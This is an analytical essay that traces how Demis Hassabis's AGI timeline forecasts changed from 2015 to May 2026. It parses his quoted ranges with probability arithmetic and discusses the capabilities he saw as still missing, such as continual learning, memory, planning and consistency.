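Fry interviewed Hassabis again for an episode that DeepMind published on 15 March 2022. She asked when, if he were a betting man, he thought the "big day" would come. He said it was coming relatively soon, and that he wouldn't be "super surprised" if it came "in the next decade or two". The transcriber added "AGI" to his answer in brackets, which is a reasonable reading because he had just been talking about a threshold that AI would cross and about signs such as an original scientific theory.

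A decade or two from that month is 2032 to 2042. "In" the next decade includes 2030, but someone confident of 2030 would not have needed to add "or two". The forecast is also much earlier than "many decades away", his phrase from 2015. If we take both remarks at face value, Hassabis brought his forecast forward by at least several years between 2015 and 2022.

Later in the conversation Fry said, "You said you've got this sort of 20-year prediction." She may have meant the founding plan, whose 20 years would end in 2030. If so, Hassabis was already talking about that plan two years before he described it to Patel. But she may have been rounding up the "decade or two" he had given ten minutes earlier, in which case the 20 years would end in 2042.

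### What language models changed

In 2019 AI was nowhere near holding a natural conversation, but three years later ChatGPT could. ChatGPT is built on the transformer, a Google design that splits text into tokens. In a process called attention, the transformer works out how relevant the surrounding tokens are to each token and mixes in information from them in proportion. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage, and small adjustments to its parameters make the right answer more likely next time. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, so developers can train very large models on very large amounts of text.

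DeepMind had also worked on attention, but Hassabis told Patel that its early versions "weren't as elegant as transformers". The company had put most of its effort into agents that learn by acting. AlphaGo's moves, for example, affect what it sees next, so they partly determine what it learns from. A language model in its main stage of training learns from a fixed set of text and doesn't interact with the things the text describes.

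Many researchers doubted that a system could understand much this way, because its words would have no grounding in the physical world. Hassabis said at Stanford that he was surprised "you could separate language" and learn it from the internet, without robots or simulations. He told Patel in 2024 that five or more years earlier he would have said that learning concepts and abstractions might take another algorithmic breakthrough, perhaps one closer to how the brain works. Instead, large models seemed to pick up concepts implicitly, and he found them "almost unreasonably effective".

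He has offered two explanations. The first is that language contains more grounding than linguists thought, so a system trained on enough of it can reconstruct much of the world. The second is that grounding comes from human feedback. After the main training, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers they prefer. The raters live in the physical world, so their judgments carry some information about it. The first explanation seems stronger, because models acquire most of their knowledge before anyone rates their answers, and Hassabis described the feedback as a very low-bandwidth channel.

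If language doesn't require a body, one of the hardest parts of AGI turned out to be easier than DeepMind had assumed, which is a good reason to expect AGI sooner. Even so, Hassabis told Patel that large models were necessary for AGI but probably not sufficient, and that they still lacked planning, search and a lasting memory of earlier conversations. He said DeepMind split its effort about equally between making models bigger and inventing whatever would be needed next.

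### From research programme to race

DeepMind used to work at some distance from Google's business. In 2016 Hassabis told Byford that DeepMind had "a pretty free rein". Google's other AI group, Google Brain, worked closely with the product teams in cycles of 12 to 18 months, while DeepMind preferred projects that took two or three years and often had no product in mind. In 2018 Hassabis told Whipple that he had sold DeepMind partly to avoid earnings calls and quarterly targets. By then DeepMind had 700 employees, 400 of them with PhDs, and Google didn't expect quick profits from them.

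Chatbots ended this arrangement. Earlier, more money would not have supplied a missing scientific idea, but companies could now scale the technology up "with engineering and money", as Hassabis said at Stanford. A company with more chips could expect to build a better model, which would bring in customers.

ChatGPT spread widely in December 2022. Around that time, Hassabis told TIME that he would advocate "not moving fast" (*DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*). In April 2023 Google merged its core AI research team with DeepMind and put him in charge of the combined unit. Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*, reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the unit would help power the next generation of products. Within weeks, Hassabis was describing product work as the current priority. He told Patel that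 he expected Google to have the most computing power of any research lab in 2024.

Hassabis compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma. A laboratory that spends extra months making a system safer falls behind one that doesn't, so each has a reason to hurry even if all would prefer to go slower. Rivalry between the United States and China adds to the pressure. In March 2022 he told Fry that it might be best to pause when AGI was close, so that mathematicians such as Terence Tao could work out the limits of the systems and perhaps prove them. A year later, a pause by DeepMind alone would mostly have helped its competitors.

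The race brought more money and computing power, which should bring AGI closer, and Hassabis said in May 2023 that progress "may even accelerate". It also meant that his unit had to compete for customers and staff with companies whose leaders were making bold claims. That gave him a reason to sound optimistic that he hadn't had in 2015, when the pressure was to reassure people.

### The forecasts of 2023 and 2024

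Hassabis made that remark on 2 May 2023 at a Wall Street Journal conference, where he gave two forecasts that are easy to confuse. First, he expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years", which is not the same as AGI. A chatbot that can write, translate and program is very general compared with AlphaGo, yet it falls well short of doing everything humans can. He then said that "we could be just a few years, maybe within a decade away". Bove doesn't quote him saying what was that far away, but takes him to mean human-level AI, which is probably right.

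The outer limit of this forecast is May 2033, nine years earlier than that of his March 2022 forecast. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, but Hassabis did not name it as his reason and mentioned only the "pretty incredible" progress of the last few years. Still, it is hard to think of anything in those 14 months, other than ChatGPT and his new job, that would have changed his forecast so much.

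He was more guarded in February 2024. When Patel asked for his timeline, he said he had no "prescribed specific numbers" because there were too many unknowns, and added, "I wouldn't be surprised if we had AGI-like systems within the next decade." "AGI-like" is looser than AGI, so this too may be a forecast of something easier. Zvi (2024), in *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, found little new in the answer. According to Shortform's summary, *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis* (2024), he gave a similar answer the same week on the podcast Hard Fork.

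Other parts of the Patel interview help explain his caution. He said nobody knew whether larger models would keep improving or hit "a brick wall". Developers could often predict how well a larger model would do at its training task, but they couldn't reliably predict from that how good it would be at other things, such as mathematics. They also had to adjust the training recipe each time they made a model larger, so he thought they should attempt at most about a tenfold increase in one step. These are all reasons to give a wide range, because they could make AGI arrive later or sooner than expected.

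The passage TIME quotes from his talk at the payments company Stripe that year is about how beneficial AI could be and gives no date, though the talk is sometimes cited as another forecast. In a separate conversation, he told TIME that a system would probably need further breakthroughs before it could come up with a new theory of physics. In August he repeated on Google DeepMind's podcast that he wouldn't be surprised if AGI came in the next decade. In the autumn he reportedly said it could come "as soon as 10 years".

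| When and where | Words | What they describe | Forecast window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, Edge essay | "a generation of talented researchers" | Human-level AI | About 2035 to 2045, if a generation is 20 to 30 years |
| November 2015, British Museum | "many decades away" | Human-level general AI | 2045 or later, if "many" is at least three |
| March 2022, DeepMind's podcast | "in the next decade or two" | AGI | By 2032 to 2042 |
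| May 2023, Wall Street Journal conference | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | Probably AGI | About 2026 to 2033 |
| February 2024, Patel | "within the next decade" | "AGI-like systems" | By February 2034 |
| August 2024, Google DeepMind's podcast | "in the next decade" | AGI | By August 2034 |
| Autumn 2024, as reported | "as soon as 10 years" | AGI | Autumn 2034 or later |

The last forecast is worded much like the earlier ones but has a very different literal meaning. "Within the next decade" makes ten years the longest wait Hassabis would expect, which leaves room for 2030 or even 2027, whereas "as soon as 10 years" makes it the shortest and rules out 2030. If he meant both literally, he contradicted himself within a few months. More likely, he was speaking loosely or the short quotation lost its context, so it would be unwise to treat it as a real move to a later date.

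The end date implied by "within a decade" also depends on when Hassabis said it. It was May 2033 when he said it in 2023 and August 2034 when he last said it in 2024. All of these windows include 2030, but only his remarks that the 20-year project was on track pointed to that year in particular.

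## From January 2025 to April 2026: ranges that moved both ways

In January 2025 Hassabis gave a shorter forecast than any he would give for more than a year. He told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was "probably a handful of years away". When Kantrowitz asked whether that meant a couple of years, Hassabis said it was "probably three to five years away". The interview was published on 23 January, so his range runs from January 2028 to January 2030.

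In Paris a few weeks later, Hassabis said AGI was "perhaps 5 years or something away", NBC Miami reported. That points to early 2030, the end of January's window. On 17 March, at a briefing in DeepMind's London offices, he said that many of the missing capabilities would appear over the next five to ten years and that "we'll start moving towards" AGI. That could be true even if AGI had not arrived by 2035. Newsio's *AI that can match humans at any task will be here* (2025) has a headline that puts AGI within that period, and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade* also makes him sound more definite than he was.

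He told Perrigo more plainly, "Maybe we're five to 10 years out." TIME published that interview on 27 April but photographed him in London on 18 March, the day after the briefing. If the interview also took place then, both statements show what he thought in the same week, and the second adds little to the first.

### Why the range got longer

In less than eight weeks, the start of the window had moved from January 2028 to March 2030, and the end from January 2030 to March 2035. He defined AGI in almost the same words all three times, so a changed definition can't explain the shift. He also didn't mention a setback. The big AI news of those weeks was a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which gave little reason to expect slower progress.

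The questions were different, though. Kantrowitz had suggested "a couple years", and people who correct someone else's number tend to stay close to it. In March Hassabis was describing a gradual process rather than picking an arrival date. Five years appears in all three answers, as the longest wait in January, the estimate itself in February and the shortest wait in March. He probably had a date around 2030 in mind throughout and was casual about how much earlier or later AGI might arrive. If so, the apparent delay comes mostly from how he phrased his answers, and his ranges are a poor guide to how uncertain he was.

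In early April, Nolan (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* that DeepMind's own researchers had also used 2030, writing in a paper that AGI could arrive by then. That claim is compatible with either of Hassabis's ranges, since people who plan for a risk need to consider early dates as well as likely ones.

### Just after 2030

Hassabis gave two forecasts in another interview with Kantrowitz, on 20 May 2025 at Google's developer conference, I/O. The Singju Post has the full transcript. When Kantrowitz asked whether AGI would need emotions, Hassabis said there was some time to study such questions because AGI was on "a five to 10 year time scale". Kantrowitz later asked Hassabis and Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had joined them on stage, whether AGI would come before or after 2030. Brin said before, and Hassabis said, "I'm just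 after."

Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025) reasonably combined the two answers in its headline. "Just after 2030" suggests 2031, while the midpoint of five to ten years from that day is November 2032. His best guess, at least when he had to choose, was therefore near the early end of his range. He answered quickly and had only two options, but the answer is useful because it names a year. It also fits a skewed forecast like Legg's of 2009, which had a long tail of later dates.

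In June he repeated the five to ten years at the SXSW festival in London, according to ClickZ's *Demis Hassabis on the Frontier of Intelligence*, and PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims* has the same range. In an interview with WIRED that month he attached a probability to it, a 50% chance of AGI in five to ten years. This sounds more precise than it is. He may have meant even odds by the tenth year, which gives a median date of mid-2035. Or he may have meant that half the probability falls between the fifth year and the tenth, in which case the median depends on how much falls earlier. If x per cent falls in the first five years and the next 50 per cent is spread evenly over the following five, the median wait in years is

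10 − x/10

If the first five years get a 20% probability, the median is eight years away, in mid-2033. For the median to fall at the end of 2030, they would need 45%, which leaves only 5% for the years after mid-2035. Hassabis is unlikely to have meant to leave so little, since he had said in the same season that nobody could be sure scaling was enough. A median between 2031 and 2033 seems more plausible, but that is a guess about what he meant.

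Some of his other dates from this period are for what comes after AGI. Fortune (2025) quoted the WIRED interview on a "golden era" of radical abundance that AGI would bring about. In February 2026 he told Fortune's editor-in-chief that a golden era of discovery would be here in "10, 15 years' time" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*). Reading that as an AGI forecast would give 2036 to 2041 and wrongly suggest that he had become much more pessimistic.

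### Two timelines at Davos

On 4 December 2025, he gave the same range at a conference in San Francisco, saying that AGI was "quite close" and "like 5 to 10 years away if you were to ask me" (Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025)). Nearly nine months had passed since the March briefing, so the range now ran from December 2030 to December 2035.

The next month, he shared a stage with Amodei at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, reminded Hassabis that a year earlier he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. "I think I'm still on the same kind of timeline," he said, according to the World Economic Forum's automated transcript. He later spoke of "my timelines of like five to 10 years away".

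These can't both be exact, because five years from January 2026 is January 2031, after the decade has ended even if it includes 2030. If five years were the shortest possible wait, there would be no chance of AGI by the end of the decade. Even odds by then made more sense in early 2025, when the end of 2030 was almost six years away and he was telling people in Paris that AGI was about five years off. By Davos, "five to ten years" seems to have become a stock phrase that he repeated without subtracting the months since. This is a rolling horizon, although a short one, and his agreement with Minton Beddoes suggests that the date he had in mind had not moved with it.

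He gave Kantrowitz the same range in Davos, for a system that would also need physical intelligence. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reported this as five to ten years "at the earliest", a qualifier he didn't use. Kantrowitz printed the interview at length in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*. Elsewhere in it, while explaining why AI would outlast any financial bubble, Hassabis said there was a question mark over timelines and asked, "Is it two years or five years?" He was talking about how soon AI would transform the world, so this isn't clearly a forecast of AGI, but it is a much shorter range than the one he had just given.

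The argument with Amodei shows why Hassabis's timeline was longer. Amodei thought models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work, and expected AI better than humans at everything in perhaps one to two years. Hassabis agreed that AI could progress quickly in coding and mathematics, because a computer can check the answers. But in chemistry or physics, someone may have to run an experiment to test a prediction. Robots break and take time to build. He expected hypothesis generation, which his definition of AGI requires, to be harder still.

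This is a good reason to expect AI to master different subjects at different speeds, and under Hassabis's definition AGI has to wait for the slowest one. Under a definition based on office work, the slowest subject might not matter. So he and Amodei could have agreed about the next two years of progress in software and still have given very different dates for AGI. They also disagreed about more than definitions. Amodei expected AI that could program and do research to speed up everything else, including the slow subjects. Hassabis thought that such a feedback loop might work in coding and mathematics, but that closing it fully in messier fields might take AGI itself.

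### "Within the next five years"

On 7 April 2026 the podcast 20VC released an interview with Hassabis, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026). He said he had a probability distribution for when AGI would arrive, and saw "a very good chance of it being within the next five years", meaning by April 2031. This was earlier than his January forecast, in which five years was the shortest wait.

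He told the host, Harry Stebbings, that this was not really closer than he had once thought. Whether that's right depends on which of his Davos answers we start from. The very good chance he gave the following April is only a moderate increase if he had given even odds by the end of 2030, but a large one if he had meant five to ten years literally. His Y Combinator talk that month, where he said "2030 or something like this", supports the first reading.

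The definition may have helped bring the date forward a little. At Davos he had included physical intelligence, which could push the date back, but on 20VC he didn't mention robots when he described AGI. He hadn't lowered the intellectual standard, though, since in India in February he still expected AGI to be able to come up with general relativity.

| When and where | Words | Forecast window | Midpoint |
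|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, Kantrowitz | "probably three to five years away" | January 2028 to January 2030 | January 2029 |
| February 2025, Paris | "perhaps 5 years or something away" | About early 2030 | None |
| March 2025, London briefing | "start moving towards" AGI over five to ten years | March 2030 to March 2035, for the start of a process | September 2032 |
| April 2025, Perrigo | "Maybe we're five to 10 years out" | April 2030 to April 2035 | October 2032 |
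| May 2025, Google I/O | "five to 10 year time scale" | May 2030 to May 2035 | November 2032 |
| May 2025, Google I/O | "just after" 2030 | About 2031 | None |
| June 2025, WIRED | 50% chance in five to ten years | June 2030 to June 2035 | December 2032 |
| December 2025, Axios conference | "like 5 to 10 years away" | December 2030 to December 2035 | June 2033 |
| January 2026, Davos panel | "same kind of timeline" as 50% by the end of the decade | Even odds by 2029 or 2030 | None |
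| January 2026, Davos panel and Kantrowitz | Five to ten years | January 2031 to January 2036 | July 2033 |
| April 2026, 20VC | "very good chance" within five years | By April 2031 | None |
| April 2026, Y Combinator | "2030 or something like this" | Around 2030 | 2030 |

The midpoints of the ranges drift from 2029 to 2033, while the answers that mention a calendar date stay between about 2029 and 2031. The calendar dates are probably the better guide, because people have to think about the year to say "just after 2030" but can say "five to ten years" out of habit.

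### Learning after training ends

The dates also depended on what Hassabis thought AI systems still couldn't do. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz that they lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency and the ability to invent hypotheses. A year later, models that reason before answering were in wide use, and he was asking for better long-term reasoning and putting more emphasis on continual learning. Otherwise his list was much the same, which may be why he gave the same range of years.

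Continual learning means that a system keeps learning from experience after its training ends and retains what it learns. A language model stores its knowledge in its parameters, which developers stop adjusting before they release it. It can still read a document or search the web and use what it finds, but this doesn't change its parameters, so it retains nothing after the conversation ends, which Kantrowitz called a "goldfish brain".

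The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on whatever it meets. A basic training step changes the parameters θ to

θ − η∇L(θ)

Here L measures the model's error on the new material, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Each step makes the model better at the new material, but the formula doesn't protect what it learned before. Because the same parameters serve many purposes, an adjustment that improves one ability can damage another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Retraining on everything would avoid it, but the original training took months.

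On 20VC, Hassabis compared the problem to how the brain consolidates memories during sleep, when it appears to replay the day's memories and work some of their content into what it already knows. An AI system might do something similar by collecting experiences while people use it, choosing those worth keeping and training on them alongside older examples. DeepMind's Atari-playing program DQN was already replaying stored experiences in 2015. Hassabis also pointed to AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero as evidence that a program can keep building on what it has learned.

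Games make this much easier, because the result of each game shows whether the program learned something useful. A chatbot that learned from its users would have to work out which of them were right. It would also keep changing after its developers had tested it for safety. In January 2026, Google had just released Personal Intelligence, a feature that gives its Gemini models access to a user's own data. Hassabis called it "baby steps" and said he wanted something that changes the model itself over time, a technique nobody had "cracked" yet.

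### Memory

Without lasting memory, a model depends on its context window, the text and other input it can consider at once. Developers have made these windows very long. Hassabis told 20VC that the approach was "a bit brute force", because "you just put everything in them."

Long contexts take a lot of computation because of the transformer's attention process. In the standard design, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Attention does give more weight to relevant tokens, so heise online wasn't quite right to report that AI treats everything in the context equally while the brain picks out what matters. The process is wasteful because the model has to keep all the tokens available and compare them all to identify the relevant ones.

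Hassabis wanted a system to store only the important things, as he thinks the brain does. But a system often can't tell what will be important until later. A remark about a food allergy seems trivial in a conversation about travel but becomes vital when the user asks for a recipe. A good memory would therefore need to compress old material without losing such details, and to find them again when the subject changes. This overlaps with continual learning but is a separate ability, since someone can remember yesterday's meeting perfectly without getting any better at their job.

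### Planning with a model of the world

People make plans that last for years. Hassabis's example to Kantrowitz was spending four years on a degree to get a better job in ten. The systems of early 2026 could plan over short periods, but he thought they couldn't plan years ahead.

One obstacle to planning is that the number of possible plans grows quickly with their length. With ten options at each step, there are 10^20 possible 20-step plans, far too many to search. Hierarchical planning, which Hassabis listed among the missing abilities, breaks the problem into smaller ones. If a planner first picks four intermediate goals, each five steps apart, it has four searches of 10^5 possibilities, or 400,000 in total. This works only if the planner picks good goals, which is the hard part.

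DeepMind's game programs show how much planning can add. At I/O, Hassabis called this planning "thinking" and said that without it, AlphaGo and AlphaZero simply played their first choice of move and were at about master level. With it, he said, they were far beyond the world champion, a gain of more than 600 points on the Elo rating scale. A player rated 600 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about 97% against them. Brin recalled that getting the same improvement without thinking would have taken about 5,000 times as much training.

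Those programs could look ahead reliably because the rules of Go are exact. Planning in the real world requires a world model, which predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the system's own actions. All such models make mistakes, and Hassabis warned that these compound over long plans. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right and one mistake ruins the plan, a 100-step plan works about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it works about 90% of the time. In practice, people can notice some mistakes and adjust the plan, so errors do less damage than in this example. Still, a small gain in accuracy makes much longer plans possible.

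In March 2025 he told reporters that world models had made good progress, and that the question was how best to combine them with planning algorithms, Newsio reported. His main evidence was that Google's Veo could generate 10 or 20 seconds of realistic video, so it must have learned something about how liquids and objects behave. Genie, another Google system, creates scenes that a user can act in. This is closer than Veo to what a planner needs, because Genie has to predict the results of actions.

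Hassabis accepted that the videos were accurate to the human eye but not to a physicist. To pour water, a robot needs accurate estimates of how heavy the jug is and when it will slip, and a convincing video may get these wrong. A good enough world model would let the robot simulate many ways of doing a task, discard those that fail and carry out the best. He hoped to combine video, images and language in a single system. If AGI includes physical intelligence, that is probably the area where the most work remained. Success there is also slowest to test, because someone eventually has to try the robot in a real kitchen.

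### Jagged intelligence

Hassabis called the systems of April 2026 "jagged intelligences". They could do something very difficult when a user phrased a question one way, but fail at something elementary if the phrasing changed slightly. He told 20VC that this inconsistency was perhaps one of the biggest problems left.

At I/O the year before, he had proposed a rough measure of AGI. An ordinary user at the time could find an obvious flaw in a chatbot within minutes, such as a school mathematics problem it got wrong or a simple game it couldn't play. With AGI, a team of experts should need a couple of months to find one. This is much like the second stage of Legg's test. The standard is demanding because a high average score isn't enough to meet it. A system that answers 99 questions in 100 correctly may still have a flaw that anyone can find quickly.

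This may happen because models learn some skills in the forms they appeared in during training, and don't always connect two versions of the same problem. If so, more training data would fix individual failures but not the underlying weakness. Reasoning helps because a model that works through a question may catch its own mistake. At I/O, Kantrowitz asked about Deep Think, a Google mode that runs several lines of reasoning in parallel and checks them against each other. Hassabis thought it was "maybe part of one" of the advances that AGI still needed.

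Consistency differs from the other items on his list because there is no obvious component to add. A developer can build a memory and test whether it works, but to show that a system has no holes in its abilities, people have to keep looking for them. AGI could therefore exist for some months before anyone had good grounds to say so.

### One or two breakthroughs, and how much scaling could do

Throughout 2025, Hassabis said that AGI would probably need one or two more breakthroughs. In December he told Axios that he meant breakthroughs on the level of the transformer or AlphaGo. In Davos he said that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but that if pushed, he would bet on needing the breakthroughs.

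His examples allow a rough check on his dates. AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 and Google published the transformer in 2017, so there were two such advances in about ten years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the average wait is five years for one and ten years for two, which happens to match "five to ten years", though Hassabis never gave this calculation. The chance of at least one within five years would be 63%, and the chance of at least two would be 26%. Two examples are too few to give a reliable rate. Far more people and money were going into AI by 2025 than in 2016, which should make breakthroughs more frequent, but a new idea also takes time to become a product, as with ChatGPT, which came out five years after the transformer.

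The alternative to a breakthrough is scaling, which means building larger models and training them with more computing power. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as computing power C rises, roughly as

error = E + a · C^(−α)

E is the error that no amount of computing power removes, and a and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If α is 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the removable part of the error by 11%, and a hundred times cuts it by 21%. Each further improvement takes much more computing power than the last, even when the law holds perfectly. We can't infer from this how useful a model will be, because a small fall in error sometimes brings a large gain in ability.

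Hassabis told 20VC that language models had almost doubled in performance with each early generation, and that this pace had to slow at some point. He said the returns were still "very substantial", though "a bit less" than at the start, and denied that they had reached a plateau. He also said that computing power was the biggest bottleneck for new ideas as well as for larger models. A method that works in a small experiment may fail in a big system, so researchers have to test it at a reasonable scale. A shortage of chips could therefore delay the breakthroughs too.

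As the existing ideas ran out, he expected laboratories that could invent new ones to pull ahead. He meant his own laboratory, and claimed that Google and DeepMind had produced about 90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI. He still thought, as he had told Patel in 2024, that AGI would need language models, and the open question was whether it would need anything else. This differs from the view he attributes to Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, that language models are a dead end.

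By April 2026 he put the chance that AGI still needed breakthroughs at about 50/50, whereas in January he had leaned towards needing them. This change is the best evidence that he had become more optimistic since Davos, although he told Stebbings that his view hadn't really changed. In the same interview he said that continual learning and other big things were still missing. That is consistent with his 50/50 estimate if he had come to think that engineers might supply some of them by improving existing methods.

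## What Hassabis said in May 2026, and why

In April 2026, Hassabis told an audience of start-up founders that his timeline for AGI was "2030 or something like this", and few people outside the industry noticed. In May he gave the same year to a much larger audience, with a margin of one year on either side, and talked about the "singularity". The margin is more useful for understanding his forecast, though the word "singularity" got most of the attention.

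### The week of Google I/O

Google opened its annual developer conference, I/O, in Mountain View, California, on 19 May. Hassabis began his part of the keynote by saying that AGI was "just a few years away", and he also closed the show. He said that AGI was "now on the horizon", in a passage that Reece (2026) quoted the next day. He thought people looking back on this time would realise that "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity".

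The ending was deliberate. In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, an interview for the news site Semafor a few hours later, Hassabis told Albergotti (2026) that "we debated it back and forth" and that he had wanted "to be authentic about what I'm thinking with AGI". Albergotti shortened the line to "We're at the foothills of the singularity", which turns a guess about how people will see 2026 in hindsight into a claim about the present.

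Hassabis gave no year in the keynote. On Wednesday, he told Axios co-founder Mike Allen in an on-stage interview that he expected AGI "around 2030, plus or minus a year". He added that it would come as a series of gradual upgrades rather than one abrupt disruption. This makes the one-year margin harder to interpret, because people could disagree about which year AGI arrived even after the upgrades were complete.

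He repeated the estimate several times that week. Fast Company Middle East's *Demis Hassabis isn’t shying away from AI’s biggest questions* (2026) quotes him as saying, "2030 is when I expect it to arrive, either plus or minus a year." He gave the video maker Roberto Nickson much the same answer that Wednesday, according to the summary published with *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything (Google DeepMind CEO Interview)* (2026), which was released on 11 June.

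The Stanford conversation took place the same week. Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, introduced the "foothills" line on stage as something Hassabis had said "earlier this week", according to McDowell's transcript. Particle.news' *DeepMind Chief Says AGI Could Arrive Around 2030 and Urges Rapid Preparation* places the conversation in early June, two weeks too late, which makes it look as if Hassabis came back to the question and reached the same answer again, when he was repeating what he had said a few days before.

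| When | Where | What he said about the date |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Google I/O keynote | "just a few years away" |
| 20 May | On stage with Mike Allen | "around 2030, plus or minus a year" |
| 20 May | Interview with Roberto Nickson | Around 2030, plus or minus a year (summary) |
| Week of 19 May | Fast Company | "2030 is when I expect it to arrive, either plus or minus a year" |
| Week of 19 May | Stanford | "only a few years away", 2030 "plus or minus a year" |
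| After his I/O appearance, published the next week | Axios | Around 2030, with 2029 a possibility (paraphrase) |

### How new the estimate was

Hassabis had used 2030 in earlier forecasts. He said "just after" 2030 at the previous I/O, and in January 2026 he told Bloomberg that he stood by a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2030, according to Bonifield (2026), in *Demis Hassabis said this might be the ‘foothills of the singularity.’ What?*.

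The margin of "plus or minus a year" seems to be more recent. In April he gave Y Combinator the year and added only "or something like this". He also spoke on 20 April at an event run by the investment firm Sequoia, but the firm's account, *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), mentions no date for AGI. The margin therefore probably dates from May or shortly before, and it may just be a tidier way of saying "or something like this".

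The main change in Hassabis's forecast was at the late end. In Davos in January 2026 he said "five to ten years", which runs to 2036, but in May his margin stopped at 2031. Axios reported that he "now" saw 2029 as a possibility, but his even odds of AGI by 2030 already implied that, and his January 2025 range had covered all of 2029. Nickson's interview also describes him as more confident of the timeline than before.

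The press tended to omit this late end. Besides the reports that gave "2029 to 2030", Fast Company Middle East's subheading has AGI arriving "by 2030", and Axios wrote that it could come in four years "or even sooner". Four years from late May 2026 falls in late May 2030, before the middle of his window. Readers who saw only these versions would have mistaken his central estimate for the latest date in his window.

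His language changed much more than his dates did. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) describes an exchange about Elon Musk at Davos in January, in which Hassabis called talk of the singularity "very premature". He told Bloomberg that the word was another name for the arrival of full AGI and that "we're nowhere near that". Four months later he said humanity was in the foothills of the singularity. His forecast, however, had moved only from a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 to AGI in 2030, give or take a year.

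This is partly because he kept changing what he meant by the word. In January he used it to mean the arrival of AGI itself. In May he told Albergotti that it meant "the era that we're in", and at Stanford he described it as the era "in and around when the advent of AGI happens". An era that begins some years before AGI can have foothills in 2026, but the arrival of AGI can't be both nowhere near and under way. Most people don't use the word in either sense. *Google I/O 2026* (2026), an article on the conference's main news, defined it as the moment when AI begins to improve itself and outpaces human intelligence. Anyone who understood his line that way took it as a much stronger claim than he says he was making.

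### The arithmetic of "plus or minus a year"

Scientists often use "plus or minus" for one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the possible values spread around their average. If a forecast follows a bell curve, about 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the centre. Suppose that this is what Hassabis meant, and that the centre is the middle of 2030, since the Axios newsletter called 2030 his central estimate. The chance of AGI by time t is then

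Φ((t − 2030.5) / 1)

where Φ is the standard table of bell-curve probabilities and the 1 is his margin in years. The end of 2029 is half a standard deviation before the centre, which gives 31%. The end of 2030 is half a standard deviation after it, which gives 69%. By the end of 2031 the chance is 93%.

Hassabis never gave a probability distribution, and people use "plus or minus a year" loosely in conversation. He could have meant a range he thought had an even chance of being right, or one he was nearly sure of.

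| Probability that AGI comes between mid-2029 and mid-2031 | By end of 2029 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 63% | 84% |
| 68% (one standard deviation) | 31% | 69% | 93% |
| 90% | 21% | 79% | 99% |

The figures for the end of 2030 are all well above the 50% he gave Bloomberg in January, if "by 2030" meant by the end of that year. On the one-standard-deviation reading, he had become 19 points more confident in four months. But if "by 2030" meant before 2030 begins, the 50% should be compared with 31%, a fall of 19 points. "The end of the decade", the phrase put to him in Davos, is ambiguous in the same way. He sounded more optimistic in May, so he more likely meant the end of 2030, but the numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether his confidence rose or fell.

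The centre of his forecast is uncertain too. If he means the start of 2030 rather than the middle, a standard deviation of one year gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, 84% by the end of 2030 and 98% by the end of 2031.

There is a way to check the late end against something else he said. In April he put the odds at about 50/50 that AGI still needed one or two big ideas. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive by the end of 2031 if it doesn't need them. For the overall chance to reach 93%, it must then also arrive by that date in 86% of the cases where it does:

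0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.86 = 0.93

That is a lot to expect from ideas nobody has had yet. If advances like AlphaGo and the transformer keep coming at random at a rate of two every ten years, the chance of at least one between late May 2026 and the end of 2031 is 67%. The overall chance is then about 84%, which is generous because it allows no time to turn the idea into a working system. So either he expected breakthroughs to come faster than in the past decade, or his margin was closer to the loose 50% range in the table. He may also have stopped believing in the 50/50 by May. Axios wrote that his prediction reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path.

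A bell curve also lacks the long tail of late dates that Legg's forecast had. A missing idea could delay AGI for decades, so the percentages for 2031 are probably too high, whatever Hassabis meant by the margin.

### Why he had become more confident

At Stanford, Hassabis said that no single result had persuaded him. He said several technologies had come together, including "several things that I thought were maybe a bit further out", but he didn't list them. He mentioned agents in almost every interview. With their use of tools, he said, they had become "genuinely useful in people's workflows" that year, though it was still early. He told Albergotti that coding was also "starting to work properly" and that AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics.

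Hassabis had told the Y Combinator audience that AGI has to be an active system that solves problems for its user and that "agents are that path", which is why agents matter to his forecast. As he reminded Fast Company Middle East, DeepMind's early game programs were agents in this sense. "Maybe we were a bit ahead of our time," he said. Those programs could act only inside a game, whereas an agent built on a language model can also draw on broad knowledge of the world.

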